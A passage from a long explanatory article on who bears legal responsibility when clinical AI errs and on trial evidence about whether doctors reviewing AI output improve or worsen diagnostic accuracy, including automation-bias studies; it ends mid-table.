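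Researchers at Johns Hopkins wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling how the technology is used. According to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), they also noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. A doctor can't avoid liability by ignoring the AI, either. BMJ Future Health (2026) gives the example of a hormone specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Following the AI may lead to needless and harmful treatment, but a doctor who overrules it must document why and is liable for the delay if the AI was right.

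Another argument concerns who can prevent errors with the least effort. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to diagnose the blood cancer myeloma. A model may be 52% sure that a cell is a plasma cell and 48% sure that it's something else, yet display only "plasma cell". The developer could fix this once, by showing the uncertainty or having the model decline to classify such cells. Otherwise every pathologist has to guess which labels are uncertain. Gitau says the design should, among other things, make it easy to disagree with the AI and require users to confirm its advice explicitly before it enters the record. He adds that hospitals must maintain their pathologists' expertise, and he regards the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution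 as unresolved.

Developers can fairly reply that they don't examine the patient and can't see that a hospital is using an adult tool on children or has ignored an update. A wrong output also isn't always a defect, since a model that errs on 2% of scans will sometimes be wrong even when it works as its maker described. Making developers pay for every error could raise prices or keep useful tools off the market. But these points support dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, and developers control what they disclose, how their tools display uncertainty and how they respond to reports of failure.

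Hospitals and manufacturers each want someone else to take more responsibility. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because many systems are opaque and their flaws are hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Buyers can settle some of these responsibilities by contract. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises them to negotiate for help with monitoring, adequate insurance for the developer, a promise to cover the buyer's losses, and the removal of disclaimers. A large hospital group might get all four, but a solo practice probably has to accept the standard terms.

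### The AMA's proposal to shield doctors

The AMA has wanted to limit doctors' liability for some time. In an earlier statement of its principles, quoted by Medical Economics, it promised to seek limits in line with "current legal approaches to medical liability". In October 2026 it proposed a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that set out who covers whose legal losses.

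In November the AMA called for federal and state laws with three main parts:

- protection for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended
- a requirement that AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data
- liability for hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors when they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error

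The insurance requirement matters because a patient may get no compensation if the law stops them from suing the doctor and the developer is a small company with no insurance.

Although critics could question it, doctors can consistently insist on making the final decision while refusing to be liable for it, if the two claims concern different senses of responsibility. In England, an NHS hospital pays the damages when a doctor it employs is negligent, but the doctor still answers to the profession's regulator and can lose the right to practise. The doctor therefore keeps the decision, the duty and any blame, even though the hospital pays. The same reasoning makes the AMA's third demand easy to defend, because a doctor whose employer requires a tool didn't choose the risk.

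The first demand is harder to judge because much depends on what "as intended" means. Many labels tell doctors to review the original images or notes. If that review is part of the intended use, a doctor who merely clicked "accept" would lose the protection, which would be reasonable. If "as intended" means only that the doctor used the tool on the right kind of patient, the law would also protect a doctor who never looked at the scan. It would then remove the stake in the outcome that Parsons and Rodman think makes the doctor's role real, and the AMA could no longer claim that doctors add accountability.

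The AMA's earlier lobbying suggests that it may favour a broad reading. A federal rule on discrimination requires doctors and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify bias in clinical algorithms and reduce the harm. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, from November 2024, says the association, which represents physicians, supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed new liability for them. That position is hard to reconcile with the August framework, under which physicians should identify unintended consequences and step in when technology fails a patient, because the federal rule requires little more than that.

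A broad shield from liability could also weaken doctors' position against autonomous AI. If the hospital and the developer pay for errors whether or not a doctor signs, a hospital manager who has read Emanuel and colleagues may ask why a doctor needs to sign. Doctors could answer that they know the patient and sometimes correct the AI, but they would need evidence for this.

### A hard case: two minutes per scan

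In an invented example, a hospital gives its radiologists two minutes for each lung scan and requires them to use an AI aid. The aid rates a nodule as benign. The radiologist looks at the images, agrees and signs, and a year later the patient has advanced cancer. The hospital then mixes the same scan, with the same AI rating, into the worklists of ten other radiologists. Eight of them accept the rating when given two minutes. When another ten radiologists get ten minutes each, three accept it.

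The radiologist's signature was one cause of the harm. But replacing this radiologist with a colleague would probably have changed nothing, whereas the extra eight minutes would have cut the chance of a miss from 80% to 30%. A correct AI rating might have helped even more.

Holding the signer responsible gives the patient someone to question, and the radiologist should explain what happened. But negligence law generally compares a doctor with competent colleagues, and eight out of ten of them did the same, so the radiologist may well not be liable. If nobody else has to answer, the patient gets no compensation. Making the radiologist pay anyway would be unfair and would achieve little, because the next radiologist would still have two minutes.

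Agreement among colleagues isn't a complete defence, though, because it shows only that the radiologist did what was usual, and a whole department can be careless. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most doctors then accept the AI's output, a comparison with colleagues partly reflects the same habit that a court ought to examine.

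The hospital is the better choice to compensate the patient. It set the pace, required the tool and has insurance, and it can recover part of the money from the developer if the developer should have found or disclosed the fault. Whether the hospital also deserves blame is less clear. A radiologist reads 30 scans an hour at two minutes each, but only six at ten minutes each. A hospital that can't hire more radiologists would leave 24 patients waiting for each hour of slower reading, and some of them have cancer too. However, the hospital could have allowed ten minutes for only the tenth of scans on which the AI's confidence was lowest. The average would then have risen to 2.8 minutes, and the radiologist would still have read about 21 scans an hour. This works only if the developer supplies a confidence level that the hospital can trust, and it would have helped this patient only if the AI's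 confidence about the nodule had been low.

The AMA's proposal would probably protect this radiologist, who looked at the images and had to use the tool, and would make the hospital or the vendor pay. That seems right here, but small changes to the facts would alter the result. A radiologist who signed without opening the images would deserve serious blame and should not be protected. One who was self-employed, paid by the scan, and chose to spend two minutes on each would also have made the hospital's decision, and should bear the hospital's share of the blame. If the department had warned managers that two minutes was too short, the managers would deserve most of the blame. Even a radiologist who can't change the schedule has a duty to report that it's unsafe.

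A lawyer in a similar hurry, with 40 minutes left to check 20 citations at four minutes each, can check ten and cut the others from the brief, along with any argument that depends on them. The radiologist can't remove a patient from the list. So a lawyer who files ten unchecked citations usually deserves more blame than the radiologist, unless a partner who knew that nobody had checked them insisted on keeping them.

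## Whether doctors using AI do better than AI alone

A doctor who reviews AI output can remove errors but can also add them. If the review adds more errors than it removes, requiring a doctor's signature makes patients less safe. Emanuel and colleagues expect this to happen as AI improves. epocrates reports that they base their argument partly on a trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who were using it. Later trials complicate their argument.

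### The break-even point

If a is again the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects and u the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils (s in the earlier formula), the accuracy of the two together is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

The first term covers the right answers that survive the doctor's review, and the second covers the wrong answers that the doctor repairs. This total is higher than a only under the earlier condition, which can also be written as

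c ÷ u > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9 to 1, so to improve on the AI, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A doctor who spoils 5% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.885. If the same doctor corrected 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy would rise to 0.905. The required ratio rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate.

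| AI's accuracy | c ÷ u must exceed | Errors a doctor must correct if u is 5% | Right answers a doctor may spoil if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12% | 21% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible | 0.5% |

A doctor who spoils 5% of right answers can't help at all once the AI passes 95.2%, even by catching every error.

In practice, improving on the AI alone may be harder for doctors than the table suggests. A better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on cases that doctors also find difficult, which lowers c. But a hospital has some control over u. For example, it could require a second doctor to agree before anyone overrules the AI on a common condition.

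### Two trials with the same six cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, along with their usual reference works and Google. The other half had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

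The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and 14 of the 50 doctors had used a chatbot once or never. The comparison also favoured the model, because Goh and colleagues refined their instructions to it over several rounds, while the doctors had to write their own. The scoring probably helped the model too. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses, and only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. A language model can list such findings in seconds, but a doctor with five more cases to finish may not take the time.

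Nobody knows why the doctors got so little from a model that did so well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial didn't test any of the suggested reasons, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. But in a related trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients, and plain access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

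Several of the same researchers then kept the six cases and the scoring but changed how doctors worked with the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote detailed instructions that turned GPT-4 into a structured partner for 70 clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The trial had two groups:

- With AI as first opinion (27 clinicians), the doctor pasted in the case and read the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before answering.
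- With AI as second opinion (43 clinicians), the doctor answered first, then pasted in the case together with those answers, and could revise them after reading the AI's response.

In both groups, the software could also produce a table that set the doctor's diagnoses beside its own, marked where they agreed, and listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The doctor could then question the software.

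Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. This is arguably the more important result, because these are the parts of the score that would affect a patient.

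GPT-4 alone scored almost the same as in the earlier trial, so Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow with the improvement. They are probably mostly right, although the clinicians in the second trial also had more experience with chatbots.

### What the 75% and the 90% mean

The 75% is the score of the second-opinion group's first answers, before those clinicians saw the AI's response, not the score of a separate control group. For that group, the trial therefore compares the same people before and after seeing the AI's response. Some of their gain may have come from taking a second look at the case, which might have helped even without AI. They also knew that the AI's opinion was coming and may have put less work into the first answer. The AI-first result is more reliable because it compares two randomly assigned groups. Reassuringly, the 75% is also close to the median of 74% that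 doctors without AI scored on the same cases in the earlier trial.

The paper reports the score for AI alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results section and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% is most likely the rounded median and the 87% the mean. The clinicians' scores of 85% and 82% are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. On that measure, the AI-first group scored only two points below the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial can't show that the two were equal, because the AI's score is based on only 30 answers, five for each case.

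The second-opinion design also had a fault. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but those answers were in the same message. In a sample of 29 such instances, the AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, without seeing any answers, its list contained all three diagnoses given by a clinician in the other group for the same case only 3% of the time. The sample covered just two of the six cases, but the gap is large.

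An echo like this makes the doctor's first answer look better supported than it is. It also lowers c, because an AI that has copied a doctor's mistake can't help the doctor find it. Engineers could prevent it by sending the model the case without the doctor's answers, saving its response, and only then asking it to compare the two. That is more reliable than instructing a model to ignore answers it has already read.

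The AI also made some answers worse. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Most of those 12 fell by one point out of four.

### A kidney trial in which doctors rejected good advice

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and a proper control group in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They recruited 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, to work on up to ten difficult cases online. Each doctor named up to three possible diagnoses for each case. Those in the AI group then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and decided whether to change their answer, as TrialX's *Reasoning enrichment with feedback* describes.

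Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three diagnoses in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone included it in 77.1% of cases.

Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group had been right in only 25.4% of cases, well below the control group. This may be chance, but it could also be because people try less hard when they know they will get help. The AI appears to add 32 percentage points when measured against the group's own first answers, instead of 20 when measured against the control group. The second-opinion result of Everett and colleagues could be inflated in the same way, though their clinicians' first answers were not unusually poor.

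Bentegeac and colleagues also counted what happened when the doctor and GPT-5 disagreed. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched to the right answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. One of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after bad advice. However, the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the figure doesn't show how well doctors resist bad advice.

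GPT-5 was right in at most 247 of these cases (178 + 69), and the doctor still ended up wrong in at least 93 of them, so u was at least 0.38. At an accuracy of 77.1%, the break-even value of c ÷ u is about 3.4, so the doctors would have had to correct more than 100% of GPT-5's errors to match it. They turned down so much of its good advice that correcting every error would not have been enough.

Bentegeac and colleagues suggest better interfaces and training in using AI. Either might work, provided it doesn't also lead doctors to accept more of the model's errors.

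### The pattern across many experiments

The meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Emanuel and colleagues cite is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). The same researchers published a successor on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026. Both reviews report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

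| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

Two almost entirely separate sets of studies thus suggest that AI helps people, but that people and AI together do worse on average than whichever is better alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies.

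However, the average in the 2024 review combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better on their own (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate and the two together 90%. People who know the subject seem to be better at judging when the AI is wrong.

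Clinical data show the same thing. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below show u and c for each study, calculated from the reported counts.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | c ÷ u | Bar |
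|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 83% | 73% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 78% | 79% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

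Clinicians using AI did better than AI alone in the last three studies, the same three in which unaided clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. Clinicians could fall short of the AI alone even when they caught most of its errors. On the knee scans, radiologists corrected two thirds of the AI's mistakes (203) but also changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones (249). Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, so the AI's accuracy in those studies is weak evidence of how accurate real products are. In the two that used real AI, on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, clinicians using AI did better than AI alone.

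There are reasons to be cautious about the averages. The −0.35 in the 2026 review comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did the searching and extracted the data, with small checks by the authors. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline may also exaggerate the loss a little, because the higher score probably owes something to luck. Most experiments also test people who have had little chance to learn how the AI behaves. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined performance when people got this feedback and worse combined performance when they didn't. Radiologists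 often don't find out how a patient's case turned out, so a hospital that sent them the outcomes might get more out of the same software.

The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI divided the work than where both answered the same question. This comparison is exploratory and can't establish cause, but one very large trial has tested such a division.

### Letting AI decide how many radiologists read a scan

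Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a system in which AI first gave each scan a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

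In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial of breast cancer screening with and without AI. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. Chance could account for the difference, but the trial met its goal of showing that the AI system was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

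These are the best results in this field because they come from real patients with two years of follow-up. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, an increase of 1.4, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell.

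MASAI also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it shows that AI with radiologists can match or beat radiologists alone, but not whether the combination beats AI alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this, although its "AI alone" option still involved doctors, because scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. The margins of error overlap, so it is uncertain how much the radiologist contributed, but there is no sign that including one did harm.

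MASAI's design avoids much of the problem in the kidney trial. A radiologist still read every image, and the AI mainly selected the scans where a second reader would be most useful, instead of giving radiologists a diagnosis to accept or reject on every scan.

### Does adding a doctor make the result worse?

The answer so far is usually yes for written cases in which a strong model already has all the relevant facts and the doctor is free to overrule it. The clearest evidence is the kidney trial, which used a recent model and found a gap of 20 points. As models improve, the argument for autonomous AI on this kind of task is likely to get stronger.

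The claim that doctors using AI do worse than AI alone is much weaker for medicine in general. The loss depends heavily on how doctor and model work together, since a redesigned workflow raised doctors' scores from 76% to as much as 85% with roughly the same model. It also depends on how much better the AI is than the doctor. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports that AI and dermatologists diagnosed melanoma about equally well across 11 prospective studies, and the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that combinations do better in such cases than where the AI has a large lead. Doctors can also improve the AI's answers. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study by Lam and colleagues (2025) in which input from physicians made generative models more accurate on complex cases.

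Nobody hands the AI a finished written case in a clinic, so it is unclear what "AI alone" would mean there. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned that their result did not support using AI for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. A fair test of AI alone would have the AI collect the information too.

A hospital choosing between the two today should therefore ask for u and c for doctors like its own on the intended task. If doctors mostly reject good advice, the hospital could restrict when they may overrule the AI or send them only the cases they are good at. Using the AI alone is reasonable only where it performs far better than doctors and its remaining errors are not dangerous.

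### Rare but serious errors

The break-even formula counts every error as one. Suppose an AI with 90% accuracy sees 1,000 patients, and the doctor spoils 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. The doctor adds 45 errors and removes 30, but the two kinds may not be equally harmful. Weighting the errors by harm changes the condition to

c ÷ u > a ÷ (1 − a) × (average harm of an added error ÷ average harm of a removed error)

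In this example, the doctor's review is worthwhile if the errors the doctor removes would have done, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as the errors the doctor adds. Weighting errors by harm can also count against the doctor, who may overrule a correct warning of a heart attack.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that models do well on common presentations and fail on rare ones, and that a good average hides these failures. They cite a test in which five general-purpose models read the same brain scan, and one mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The two conditions need very different treatment. A single scan can't show how often such errors happen, and doctors misread rare cases too. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI reduced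 the number of very low scores, so it seems to have prevented some of the doctors' worst answers.

But that trial was unlikely to reveal a rare fault in the AI, because it used only six cases and Goh and colleagues had excluded exceedingly rare conditions. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one patient in 100, the chance that six cases include such a patient is about 6%. Recruiting more doctors doesn't raise that chance, because they all see the same six cases. Most other research has a similar limitation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that they usually measured short-term performance on a task and not what happened to patients.

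MASAI had more than 50,000 women in each group but found only 82 interval cancers in one and 93 in the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. A trial comparing AI alone with a doctor using AI on a similarly rare harm would have to be at least as large. Researchers can run smaller studies by planting dangerous errors in the AI's output and measuring how often doctors catch them, but these studies don't show how often a real system would make such errors.

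## Whether doctors notice AI errors, and what helps them

Researchers have to know where an AI's mistakes are to measure how often doctors catch them. Some plant mistakes by editing the AI's advice before doctors see it, and others use the mistakes a real model makes on cases with a known answer. In both kinds of experiment, doctors miss many errors, even after training in AI. It is harder to say how many they would miss on an ordinary working day.

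### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues report a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output, so they should have been on their guard. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each case or ignore it. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted it.

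Half of the physicians received sound advice on all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six. Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

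This trial compares flawed advice with sound advice and had no group working without AI. The 84.9% score includes any help from the sound advice. Doctors in the second group missed that help on three cases, even if they rejected every planted error. If the two groups did equally well where both had sound advice, the second group scored about 62% on the flawed cases (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), or 23 points less. If, for example, the same doctors would have scored 70% without AI, 15 of the 23 points would be help they didn't get and 8 would be harm from the errors. The real split is unknown, so the trial doesn't show that these doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

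An older mammography experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate scans on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with an AI suggestion for each scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Even inexperienced radiologists would hardly get four in five ratings wrong on their own, so the wrong suggestions must have caused many of the errors.

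A later study in the journal *Radiology* tracked readers' eyes as they examined mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly left a cancer unmarked. Readers also looked at these scans less closely. Such errors of omission are difficult to design against because there is no mark on the screen for the radiologist to question.

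### Doctors who could have learned that the AI was wrong

In most experiments, doctors never find out whether the AI's advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), they got feedback after every patient. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

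In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Out of 30 patients, that is about ten fewer treated, which would mean five fewer recoveries. Physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, on a scale where 50 was the correct answer.

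In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both. People also tend to overrate useless treatments when no AI is involved, so the difference between the two ratings is a better measure of the labels' influence than either rating alone.

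This is partly because a doctor who follows the AI collects less evidence against it. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. But physicians had better evidence in the second experiment, where a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate.

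Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them the AI was unproven. They also recruited online and took participants' word that they were doctors. Even so, the result is a warning to hospitals that expect staff to discover a faulty model through experience. A department that compares outcomes across all its patients is much more likely to find the fault than any one doctor.

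### Errors that real models made

Planted errors may be more or less convincing than the errors a model makes by itself. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working model that estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, a routine task in pathology. Twenty-eight trained experts assessed 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with the model's estimates. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

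The experts' estimates improved overall with the AI. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because pathologists' estimates vary a good deal on this task and no group repeated it without AI.

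An expert doesn't have to accept the AI's answer to be misled by it. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × expert's own estimate + w × AI's estimate

The AI's estimate had almost as much weight as the expert's, so w was close to one half. Suppose an expert would estimate 20% alone and the AI's estimate is 40%. The expert settles on 30%, which feels like a cautious compromise but is on the wrong side of the threshold. The laboratory may then run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour in it, and the test may miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

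The experts made half of the estimates under time pressure. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts gave the AI more weight when rushed. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A doctor and an AI can independently make the same mistake on a hard case, so a doctor's agreement with a wrong AI isn't always the AI's fault. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a good way to allow for this. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. In the other 120, the assistant ran without showing the doctor anything.

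The AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. In those consultations, doctors' own first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion may therefore have added 17 percentage points, though the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). Most other studies don't measure how often doctors reach the same wrong answer without seeing the advice, so their figures for how often doctors "follow" wrong advice are probably too high.

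Doctors also included the right diagnosis among their three answers more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%), though consultations with it took about 11% longer. The gain was largest on the hardest cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter. That pattern needs confirmation, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors got wrong, and this definition itself makes the assistant look better on those cases. Neither group had reference works, which probably also made the assistant look more helpful, and the paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

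### Training and warnings

Doctors catch an AI error only if they have a reason to check and the check reveals the error. The main remedies act on different parts of this process.

| Remedy | How it should help | Who would usually provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The doctor knows what mistakes to expect | Hospital or medical school |
| General warning | The doctor is more doubtful of every output | Developer |
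| Explanation | Checking takes less effort | Engineers and HCI designers |
| Answering first | The doctor has an independent answer to compare | HCI designers and hospital |
| Signal on each case | The doctor checks the riskiest cases more carefully | Engineers and HCI designers |

Training alone is clearly not enough, since the physicians in the first Lahore trial had 20 hours of it and still lost points because of the planted errors. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The case for teaching people at the start of their careers is stronger. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes cancers that pathologists missed because of AI assistance, finds young pathologists the most vulnerable, and recommends teaching them the AI's limitations early. But the best-protected readers in the mammography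 study had years of experience reading scans, which a course on AI can't provide.

General warnings seem even less effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A warning that accompanies every case can cause the same fatigue as false sepsis alerts, and it doesn't help clinicians identify the cases where the advice is wrong.

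### When an explanation helps

Early experiments didn't support the common assumption that doctors will catch more errors if the AI explains itself, and in some of them explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests this is because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In its five experiments outside medicine, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. They helped on hard tasks and when they were easy to understand. A bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

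This fits the earlier formula for when a professional has reason to look again, because an explanation can make the second look easier or more likely to reveal an error. In the earlier medication example, the date of the kidney test would show the doctor in seconds that the AI had used an old result. But suppose an aid flags a lung nodule as suspicious because its edge is irregular. To check that, the radiologist has to examine the nodule, as he or she would have done without the aid, so the explanation saves no work even though it may sound just as convincing.

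Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for AI explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

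| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
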